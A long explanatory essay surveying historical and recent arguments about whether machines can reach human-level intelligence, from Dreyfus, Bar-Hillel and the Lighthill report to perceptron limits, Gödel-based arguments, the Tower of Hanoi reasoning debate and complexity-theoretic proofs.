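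The remaining problem is circularity. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled, so a computer would seem to have to settle every word before it could settle any. Dreyfus found the same problem in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends partly on whether capturing it would allow a forced mate, and a full definition of the other conditions will eventually refer to pieces in danger. A human player avoids the circularity by making "danger" only as precise as the move requires.

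Papert replied that the racehorse argument also applied to people. Dreyfus had objected that a machine would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person because it had left something out. Any person who is not superhumanly quick, well informed and objective will sometimes do worse than another person for the same reason. Papert called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". He also thought the phrase "infinity of facts" was too vague to prove anything about brains or computers.

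Papert answered Dreyfus's charge of circularity with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could solve them, because x depends on y and y depends on x. But adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert could also point to a working program by Guzman at MIT, which divided a drawing of a scene into separate solid objects. It did this by combining many individually ambiguous local clues, such as places where one edge runs into another.

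Papert's equations show that mutual dependence is not a logical obstacle, though he agreed that resolving ambiguity in speech, pictures and text was a serious practical problem. His answer about the racehorse is less complete. If someone at the track says that the jockey has just fought with the owner, even a beginner can see that it may matter, without having listed jockeys' quarrels as a factor beforehand. This takes no superhuman ability, and Dreyfus was right that no program of the 1960s could do it. Papert thought one should first ask whether a program did badly "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". In his view, intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge and being able to use it, and the early programs had almost no knowledge.

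### Rules for breaking rules

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) shifted his attack to what he called the epistemological assumption, which holds that rules can describe all non-arbitrary behaviour and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it. One can accept this assumption without believing that people follow rules in their heads. For example, a cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not consult this formula, but it describes what they do, and one might hope to build a machine that uses it.

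Dreyfus thought ordinary language was a counterexample, and he altered Bar-Hillel's sentence to show why. "The idea is in the pen" makes sense among people discussing promising authors. A machine with rules about which objects fit into playpens, pigpens and fountain pens could not interpret it, because an idea has no size. A listener notices that the phrase is odd and understands it anyway. For the machine to do the same, a programmer would have to supply rules for breaking the rules, and speakers could then break those too. Another option is to have the machine revise its rules after being corrected, but Dreyfus rejected this because the machine would always lag behind people.

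The argument is strong against writing a rule for every use of a word, but much weaker against programs that learn. People also learn language from examples and corrections, and a learner that has seen enough odd phrases may understand a new one the first time. Dreyfus allowed that a neural network could conceivably recognise a melody in its many variations, although he doubted that a program of explicit rules worked the way people do.

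### Attempts to write the knowledge down

Before Bar-Hillel's demonstration, McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the best-known early plan for giving a machine common sense. His "advice taker" would be a program that people could improve by telling it facts in a formal language, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked inside. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what it is told.

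In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has sixteen premises. Some give locations: the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county. Another is that if one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third. Others allow walking within the home and driving within the county. From these the program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will get the person to the airport, and its conclusion is an instruction to walk to the car. The program deduces that one can drive from home to the airport, because storing such facts would take a separate sentence for every pair of places. This is the right way to deal with Bar-Hillel's chairs, which he wrote about two years later.

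A machine with common sense would have a vast number of facts in its memory, and McCarthy knew that reasoning from all of them at once would take too long. He planned to file facts by subject, so that a program with the goal of being somewhere would look up the rules about going places.

Bar-Hillel was at the conference, and in the *Discussion of the Paper* he recommended McCarthy's paper to the *Journal of Half-Baked Ideas*, which I. J. Good had recently proposed. He said that the traveller might do better to call a taxi or cancel the flight, and that the premises left out the time. Above all, he did not think there could be a program that would take any problem and "divide all facts in the universe" into the relevant and the irrelevant. McCarthy replied that he had not meant to solve a practical travel problem. He thought even this small example showed the conceptual difficulties, and that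 adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved them.

Even small examples of common-sense reasoning proved hard. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. A logical description of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same, so the programmer has to state that too. For example, the programmer has to state that walking to the car does not move the airport or empty the car's fuel tank. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer may need up to 100,000 statements that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. By the 1990s logicians had largely solved this version of the problem by writing one statement for each kind of fact, listing everything that could change it and ruling out any other cause. Meanwhile, philosophers including Daniel Dennett had begun using the name for the wider problem of how a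 thinker can ignore nearly everything it knows and still notice what matters. Bar-Hillel had asked much the same question in 1958, and the logicians' solution did not answer it.

In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. He thought a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence, and said that anyone who doubted this could multiply the figures by ten. Dreyfus objected that everyday knowledge does not divide into countable facts. Recognising a chair involves understanding how it relates to the shape of the human body, to getting tired and to the custom of having furniture, and none of these can be separated from the rest of human life.

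Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, started in 1984, was something like a test of Minsky's approach. Lenat's staff spent decades entering common-sense facts and rules by hand. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, a publisher's announcement of a book by the computer scientist Peter Denning, Cyc had 25 million entries after forty years. That is two and a half times Minsky's most generous figure, yet Cyc did not become generally intelligent. The comparison is rough, since an entry in Cyc may not be what Minsky meant by an element, but it still counts heavily against the hope that a few million hand-written facts would be enough.

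Denning goes further and concludes that Cyc confirmed that much of what makes people experts cannot be stated in propositions. The project's results could also have been disappointing because there was too much to type in, or because Cyc was bad at finding the entries it needed.

### Learning the knowledge from text

The researchers who eventually made more progress stopped writing the knowledge down. Eponymous Pickle's *AI and Tacit Knowledge* (2021) quotes the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati on a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton jokingly called giving computers knowledge about each task "Intelligent Design". He preferred "Learning", in which people supply only examples. Language models also learn from examples. A network that predicts well what people put in boxes, and what they put boxes in, has learned something about which things fit inside which, even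 though nobody entered the size of a box.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of such knowledge in 2011. He named its items Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in the early 1970s. Each is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. As in Bar-Hillel's sentences about the inkstand, the neighbouring words are almost the same in both, and the reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container.

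The best program in a 2016 contest resolved 58 per cent of the pronouns correctly, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences resolved about 90 per cent. Researchers then built a larger and harder collection called WinoGrande, on which people score about 94 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on it. Some of the test's original supporters concluded that it had been a worse measure of common sense than they had hoped.

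In 2020, sixty years on, Bar-Hillel's description of translation software was still fairly accurate. In *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote 1,200 test items, each consisting of a sentence and two contrasting translations. Each sentence contained an ambiguous word or ambiguous grammar, and choosing the right translation took one of seven types of common sense. The best accuracy of any translation program was 60.1 per cent, where guessing would give about 50, and none scored above 31 per cent on a measure of consistent reasoning. Language models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-2, stayed below 72 per cent when they judged the translations. These results are now dated, since GPT-2 is tiny by present standards.

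In February 2026 the programmer Mark Dominus tried Bar-Hillel's sentence on Anthropic's model Claude and published the result in *Language models imply world models* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026). He gave Claude only the sentence, without the story about John, and asked what "pen" meant. Claude answered that it was most likely a playpen or an animal pen, "since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen". The meaning was right, and the reason was the one Bar-Hillel had given.

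This is weak evidence, as Dominus pointed out, because Bar-Hillel's article and later discussions of it are presumably in Claude's training data. A model could have learned the answer to this famous example without learning anything general about boxes. Dominus therefore asked a less famous question, what "suit" means in "what suit was the king". Claude chose playing cards. When Dominus changed "suit" to "color" and added that the sentence was a translation from German, Claude answered that it could well be about cards, because German players call a suit *Farbe*, which means colour. Claude did worse on grammar, accepting "soot" as a plausible reading although it would make the sentence ungrammatical. These questions are better evidence than the pen example because their answers are less likely to be in Claude's training data, but there were only a few of them, in one informal conversation.

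Bar-Hillel made two separate claims, that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that no imaginable program could have this knowledge. If programs can now resolve sentences like his, at least one of these claims is false. Dominus accepts the first and concludes that Claude probably has something like a model of a substantial part of the world. Anyone who thinks that Claude knows nothing about boxes has to reject the first claim instead and say that patterns in text are enough. On either view, Bar-Hillel was wrong about what a program could do, though people can still disagree about whether correct answers show understanding.

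Weaver was closer to right than Bar-Hillel allowed. A language model works only from words, as Weaver supposed, but the words that help it interpret "pen" are mostly in its training texts, not on the same page. Those texts come close to being the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel dismissed.

In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the problem remains unsolved, and uses physical reasoning as an example. A robot in a real building will rarely have a complete map, so it has to reason from partial information about objects, geometry, time and what has happened to the objects so far. Marcus wants researchers to build machines with explicit models and reasoning tools for this, which is closer to McCarthy's plan than to training a larger language model. A language model that can explain why a box does not fit in a pen might still fail to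 pack a real cupboard.

### Tacit knowledge and the body

The philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the term "tacit knowledge" with his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, observing that people can know more than they can tell. Denning uses this idea to argue against human-level machine intelligence in *Turing's Mistake*, a short book that its publisher has announced with a 2027 copyright date. Denning thinks AI researchers went wrong when they followed Turing in assuming that intelligence can exist without a body.

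Denning names five areas of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. His argument starts from what he calls the representation problem, which is that a computer can work only on physically encoded data and instructions. People cannot put their tacit knowledge into words, and nobody knows how the body holds it. A virtuoso violinist can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how. Denning concludes that people cannot encode this knowledge for a machine, so the machine cannot have it. Context raises the same difficulty, because every remark depends on assumptions from earlier conversations, which depended on still earlier ones.

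The conclusion follows only if somebody has to encode a machine's knowledge, but a machine can also acquire knowledge through training. A trained network's connection strengths are a physical, digital encoding of its skill, yet nobody could easily put them into words. Table tennis is an example. In the 1960s Dreyfus doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm that had learned largely in simulation won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

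Denning comes close to conceding that tacit knowledge can exist in a computer when he predicts that neural networks will form their own, which people will be unable to read. If they do, he would have to show that this knowledge differs too much from human tacit knowledge to do the same work.

The philosopher Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models could have tacit knowledge, as Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if the same inner state helps to cause all the behaviour that fits the rule. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this standard, but Budding argues that the design of language models allows them to. The definition suits a speaker's knowledge of grammar, which most people use correctly but cannot explain. It leaves out other things that Denning calls tacit, such as how a musician feels while playing.

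Dreyfus had already argued in 1972 that the body matters to recognition. He wrote that what people take an object to be affects how its traits look, so they do not identify it by checking off separate traits. The haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who believes the apple is wax, but could look like moisture to someone who believes it is real. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov apply the work of Martin Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main influences, to language models. They argue that a model relates words only to other words, while time, mood and practical concerns anchor a person's understanding. A model might therefore write an account of what Aristotle learned from Galileo, who lived about nineteen centuries later. They argue that such fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations, are unavoidable in models of the present design.

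They concede that the leading models are now less likely to get the Aristotle question wrong, but they attribute this to filters that hide an unchanged defect. The theory is hard to test if errors support it but their disappearance doesn't weaken it. They also claim that a model cannot decline to answer. It has to produce some words, but those words can be "I don't know", and developers can train it to use them when it is unsure.

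The standard of human-level machine intelligence covers only intellectual tasks, so a machine could meet it without being able to play the violin. But much intellectual work depends on what people learn from having bodies and living among others, and a good deal of that knowledge gets into their writing. In KMWorld's *Why Embodied Knowledge Matters and Why AI Doesn't Understand*, the columnist asked a model to respond to the column as a seventeenth-century Frenchman and found the scorn in the result plausible, if generic. The columnist noted that such imitations work better for the classes of people who were allowed to speak in ways that others could preserve.

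## Arguments that machines had reached a limit

Denning's argument about tacit knowledge is hard to test, because nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to know. Other critics relied on arithmetic and mathematical proof. Some pointed out that the number of possibilities a program might have to search soon exceeds what any computer can search. Minsky and Papert proved that simple neural networks cannot compute certain functions, and the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can equal a human mind. The calculations and theorems are correct, and most of the disagreement has been about what follows from them.

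### The combinatorial explosion

A program that chooses a move by looking ahead may have to consider every legal move, every reply to each, and so on. If each position offers b legal moves and the program looks n moves ahead, counting both players' moves, it has bⁿ sequences to examine. Papert took 30 as a plausible average for chess and 7 for checkers. At six moves, that gives 30⁶ = 729 million sequences in chess and 7⁶ = 117,649 in checkers. Each further move multiplies the chess figure by 30, so a computer 30 times as fast can look only one move further ahead.

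Critics could underestimate this growth too. Dreyfus wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves", and his MIT colleague Huston Smith repeated the claim. With 7 moves per position, there are about 80 quadrillion sequences of twenty moves, and a computer that examined a million a second would need about 2,500 years to examine them all. Dreyfus had argued that checkers was in a different class from chess because it was supposedly easy. Papert replied that the two games differ only in degree. Both have an obvious perfect method, looking ahead to the end of the game, but no real computer could carry it out for either.

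The explosion rules out exhaustive search, but a program can often skip most of the sequences and still choose an equally good move. If it has found a safe move and then finds that the opponent can answer another move by winning a queen, it can reject that other move without examining the opponent's remaining replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning. If the program examines moves in the best order, a six-move search in chess ends at 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. The growth is still exponential, but the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

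Heuristics cut the search further, at the risk of missing a good move. Greenblatt's chess program examined only moves it rated plausible. It could vary this standard with depth, considering every legal move for the first few moves ahead and so avoiding the traps that catch novices. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a mixture of such methods to prove that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, although the game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

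People face the same combinatorial explosion as computers, yet they play good chess while considering very few positions. Good play therefore does not require examining every position, and the same is true of any other task that people do well. The combinatorial explosion is thus no proof that human-level performance is out of reach. A machine would need short cuts, and the argument does not settle whether anyone can find them.

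### The Lighthill report and SHRDLU

James Lighthill thought that AI researchers had not found them and were unlikely to do so soon. Britain's Science Research Council, which was getting more and more requests to fund AI research, had asked him for an outsider's view. He spent about two months reading and corresponding with researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with comments by four other scientists in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

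Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much harsher about the research meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots". This included programs that played games or solved puzzles, as well as machines with hands and eyes. He blamed the field's disappointments partly on a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion".

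Lighthill reasoned that a general-purpose program needs a large store of knowledge, and that the number of ways to combine the items grows much faster than the store. For example, 100 facts can form 161,700 groups of three, while 1,000 facts can form about 166 million. Programs that reasoned from general logical principles had failed because of this growth. The successful programs relied on detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject, such as how chemical structures show up in mass spectrometer data. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

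The best evidence against him was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd had written for his doctorate at MIT. A user typed ordinary English sentences about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. SHRDLU carried out commands to stack the blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what was or had been on the table. One of Winograd's examples, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", could mean that the pyramid should go onto a block that is in the box, or that a pyramid already on a block should go into the box. SHRDLU could check where the pyramid and the blocks were and rule out a reading that did not fit.

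Some researchers told Lighthill that Winograd's program SHRDLU had restored their confidence in AI, so he added a postscript about it. He admired Winograd's thesis but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient to make slow conversation possible" about a tabletop. The table held so few objects that the program could settle ambiguities by proving theorems about those objects. He argued that the same methods would run into the combinatorial explosion in a much wider world.

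McCarthy answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (McCarthy, 1974). He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill had used the word to mean stored human knowledge, and had supposed that a chess program's skill lay in its formula for scoring positions. Experiments had shown that programs' mistakes usually came from failing to examine the right line of play, and less often from misjudging the position at the end of one. McCarthy considered problems like this the proper subject of AI. Anyone who solves a problem has to pick out the relevant information from everything they know, "whether the solver is man or machine", and Lighthill's categories had no place for studying how this is done.

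McCarthy was right that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for twenty years, but he did not claim that anyone had a general way round it. He admitted that some researchers had briefly expected too much of general-purpose theorem provers, and that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published predictions that failed. He also mentioned a £250 bet that depended on chess programs improving by 1978. He lost it that year, when David Levy, a Scottish chess master, beat the best program.

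Lighthill's doubts about SHRDLU proved correct. Nobody extended its methods to ordinary conversation, and Winograd himself later gave up the approach. Lighthill was also right that no general-purpose system would appear in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate about later periods. His predictions about particular tasks were less accurate. He wrote that machine recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", but by 1998 a system using neural networks was reading several million bank cheques a day.

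Today's language models discuss a much larger world than SHRDLU's table. Once trained, they calculate the next word directly from the words in front of it, rather than by trying out combinations of stored facts. For texts of the same length, the calculation takes about as long for tax law as for coloured blocks. Neither Lighthill nor McCarthy was discussing this kind of short cut in the 1970s.

The report did great damage to AI in Britain. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), funding for basic research dried up quickly. The overview published with the online edition describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a research council meeting in September 1982 led to new funding under the government's Alvey programme.

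The mathematical argument was probably only part of the reason. Edinburgh's researchers wanted an expensive American computer, and they had been quarrelling among themselves. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the most eminent, sided with Lighthill against his colleague Donald Michie. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented the report as independent. Agar also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long view that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone could fully accept the argument about the combinatorial explosion and still think that basic research was the way to deal with it.

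### What a perceptron cannot compute

Minsky and Papert's limit applied to a much more precisely defined kind of machine. The simplest perceptron is a single threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's training procedure changes the weights whenever the output is wrong. If any set of weights gives the right answer for every example, the procedure will find one.

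For some functions there is no such set. Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. A unit that computed exclusive-or would have to satisfy four conditions:

- When both inputs are 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- When only the first input is 1, the output is 1, so w₁ > t.
- When only the second input is 1, the output is 1, so w₂ > t.
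- When both inputs are 1, the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions, and no amount of training or computing power can find them.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert studied a more powerful version of the perceptron. Its input is a grid of black and white points. Each unit in the first layer receives some of the points and can compute any function of them, and a threshold unit combines the results. A first-layer unit that received the whole grid could compute the answer by itself. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points at least one of these units must receive for the perceptron to compute a given property of the grid.

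To compute parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, a perceptron needs at least one unit that takes all n points as input. The proof uses the fact that rearranging the points does not change how many are black. A perceptron that computes parity will therefore still do so after its weights are averaged over every possible rearrangement. The total that it compares with the threshold is then a polynomial in k, the number of black points, and the degree is at most the largest number of points that any unit takes as input. The total must be above the threshold when k is odd and below it when k is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as k goes from 0 to n. This requires a polynomial of degree at least n. Exclusive-or is the case where n = 2.

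They also proved that no fixed number of points per unit is enough to tell whether a figure is in one piece on grids of every size. Other properties, such as convexity, are easy to detect. Three points per unit are enough for convexity, because a figure is not convex if a white point lies on the line between two black ones.

These theorems do not cover networks with more layers of adjustable units, and such networks can compute exclusive-or easily. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A final unit subtracts the second answer from the first and outputs 1 if the result is greater than a half. In 1969 nobody had a good general method for training the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension [to many layers] is sterile" and said that checking this judgment was an important research problem.

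Networks with several layers of threshold units were hard to train. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust it. If a smooth curve replaces the jump, a slight change in any weight has a small effect on the final error, which can be calculated. Backpropagation calculates these effects layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Several people had found versions of the method earlier, but it became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way learned useful features on their own. Rumelhart's group used exclusive-or as one of the problems to demonstrate it.

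In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert argued that the experiments with backpropagation were small and might not scale up. This was a fair concern at the time, but developers now use backpropagation to train language models with hundreds of billions of weights. The book's theorems still hold, but they give no reason to doubt these models, which differ from the perceptrons that Minsky and Papert studied.

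### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In "Minds, Machines and Gödel", published in 1961, Lucas gave a fuller version of the argument that Taube used the same year. He considered a machine that proves statements of arithmetic by fixed rules and never contradicts itself. From its rules, one can construct a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "this machine never proves G". The machine would contradict itself if it proved G, so it never proves G, and G is therefore true. Lucas argued that a person can see by this reasoning that G is true, while the machine cannot prove it, so the person is not that machine. Because the same reasoning works for any other machine, he concluded that the mind is not a machine at all.

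The weak point of Lucas's argument is the assumption that the machine is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that a person can show only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and nobody could simply see this about a machine complicated enough to be a plausible model of a human mind. Lucas replied that people are consistent in the way that matters, because they give up contradictions when they notice them. But a machine could also correct the mistakes it noticed, and this wouldn't show that its rules are consistent.

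Turing had already dealt with much of this in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. A person who stumps one machine has also beaten only that machine. Another might answer the same question correctly, for example because it has G among its axioms, although it would have an unprovable statement of its own. In a 1947 lecture he had put the point about mistakes more strongly: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

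Even if Lucas was right about the nature of minds, his argument gives little reason to doubt that machines could reach human-level intelligence in practice. Hardly any intellectual work depends on proving the statement G for one's own rules, so a machine that could never do this might still do everything people are paid to do.

### Theory barriers and Turing barriers

Papert wanted critics to say what kind of limit they had in mind. His 1968 memo used "Turing barrier" for something that no finite machine can ever do, and "theory barrier" for a limit set by what people know at the time. It also described economic barriers, which arise when an idea needs more money than anyone will provide, and people barriers, which arise when too few people have the talent and knowledge to work on it. He expected money and people to be the main obstacles to a mildly intelligent robot, because it would need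 so much knowledge.

Turing had proved the best-known example of a Turing barrier in 1936. No program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, called Oracle, one could write another program, Contrary, that uses Oracle to predict whether a given program will stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When run on its own text, Contrary would stop if Oracle predicted that it would run forever, and run forever if Oracle predicted that it would stop. Oracle would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. People cannot solve the problem for every program either, as Papert said of a related limit in logic.

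Papert charged that Dreyfus kept mistaking theory barriers for Turing barriers. He called this the "unthinkable fallacy", which means declaring a procedure impossible only because one cannot think how to carry it out. One example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal". Papert replied that some real vision programs made the same mistake as people. Another example was Dreyfus's worry about a circular definition of "danger" in chess. Programmers routinely use definitions that refer back to themselves, such as defining the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, with the factorial of 0 set at 1.

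Papert's favourite example was a chess game that Dreyfus himself played. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

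That is a reasonable reading of the sentence, but Dreyfus had also written that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus's way of locating that limit had failed. If it was not, because it played well but was not a champion, then Dreyfus was denying only that machines would soon outdo nearly everyone, and most AI researchers had more modest aims. One game against an amateur could not show how far chess programs would go, but it did show that the earliest programs were a poor guide to later ones.

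Papert's distinction does not show which kind of barrier a field faces. Failure to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists, but it is no evidence that one will turn up soon. To establish a Turing barrier, a critic needs a proof that specifies the class of machine, the task and the standard of success. The exclusive-or theorem, for example, states that no single threshold unit can compute the exclusive-or of two inputs correctly in all four cases. Changing any of these specifications can remove the limit. Two layers of units can compute the function, and a single unit can get three of the four cases right.

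Gary Stager and Sylvia Martinez, who write about education, apply Papert's distinction to current models. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, they argue that people who treat language models' errors as evidence of a permanent limit are repeating Dreyfus's mistake. They point out that face recognition, chess and translation all once looked impossible to some experts. These examples are a good reason for caution about claims of a permanent limit, but they don't show that the next barrier will fall, so each claim needs to be checked separately.

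### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely discussed recent claim came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

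To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Each model had to write out the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked every one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also began to write out less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm and asking them only to carry it out made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

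Alex Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen pointed out that some tests on another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet models scored zero for failing these tests. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes wrote that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

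Lawsen was plainly right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger cases from a revised version. The argument about length is less convincing for the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, the 12-disk solution fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but the models were failing at eight disks. They also tended to make their first wrong move early, at around move 40 of the 255, and shortening the answer to save space would not by itself explain an illegal move.

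Later tests supported each side on a different puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they worked in small stages, but solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once they were given solvable versions. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models make one move at a time and see the new position after each, but this did not delay their collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

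A system that makes occasional mistakes might seem bound to fail at any long task. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets T moves right in a row with probability pᵀ. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, it has about an 8 per cent chance of completing 255 moves. A Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the model would need to make fewer than one error in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of solving it.

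This calculation assumes that nothing catches the errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed all the moves for twenty disks without a mistake. It asked a language model for one move at a time, discarded answers that looked faulty, and took repeated votes until one answer led by a fixed margin. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where k is the margin. At 99 per cent accuracy and a margin of four votes, the chance of completing all million moves is about 99 per cent. The system carried out the procedure reliably, but the prompts told the model how to choose each move, so the result does not show that it could discover a procedure itself.

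Together, these results show a real weakness in the models of 2025 when they worked alone, but not a fundamental barrier. Apple's tests had a clear task and a clear standard, a complete list without a single illegal move. But the conclusion was about "current approaches", a much wider class than the handful of models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of those models, met a different standard when Lawsen asked for a program, and a system built around a language model met the original one. Shojaee and colleagues objected that using tools shows nothing about understanding, and compared it with a student using software in an exam on integration. Excluding tools makes sense when testing what a model can do unaided, but it cannot settle what machines can do, and companies mostly use these models with tools. The tests also did not compare the models with people, many of whom would make a mistake somewhere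 in 255 moves if they had to write them all down without touching the disks. Language models have since found proofs of famous open problems, which is hard to reconcile with a general barrier to reasoning in 2025.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offered a proof rather than an experiment. They imagine an engineer who has ideal conditions, including as many examples of human behaviour as the engineer has time to collect. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. From these, the engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given length, whose responses are human-like noticeably more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always meet even this very low standard unless a widely held assumption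 in computer science is false. They conclude that nobody will build human-level AI this way in practice.

The proof assumes that no efficient method, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. It shows that a method for the engineer's task would also solve a learning problem already known to be at least as hard as anything in NP. It is therefore an argument about the combinatorial explosion that is supported by a theorem.

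Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published a rebuttal the same year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argued that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that a method cannot handle every possible pattern of situations and responses, including those that mathematicians construct to be as hard as possible. But the engineer has to learn only the pattern in human behaviour, and nobody has shown that it is one of the hard ones.

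Finding the shortest route that visits every town on a map is as hard as any problem in NP if the method has to work for all maps, but it is easy if the towns all lie along one straight road. Human behaviour is more complicated than that, but it has a great deal of structure, and a learning method that suits the structure may do far better than the worst case suggests.

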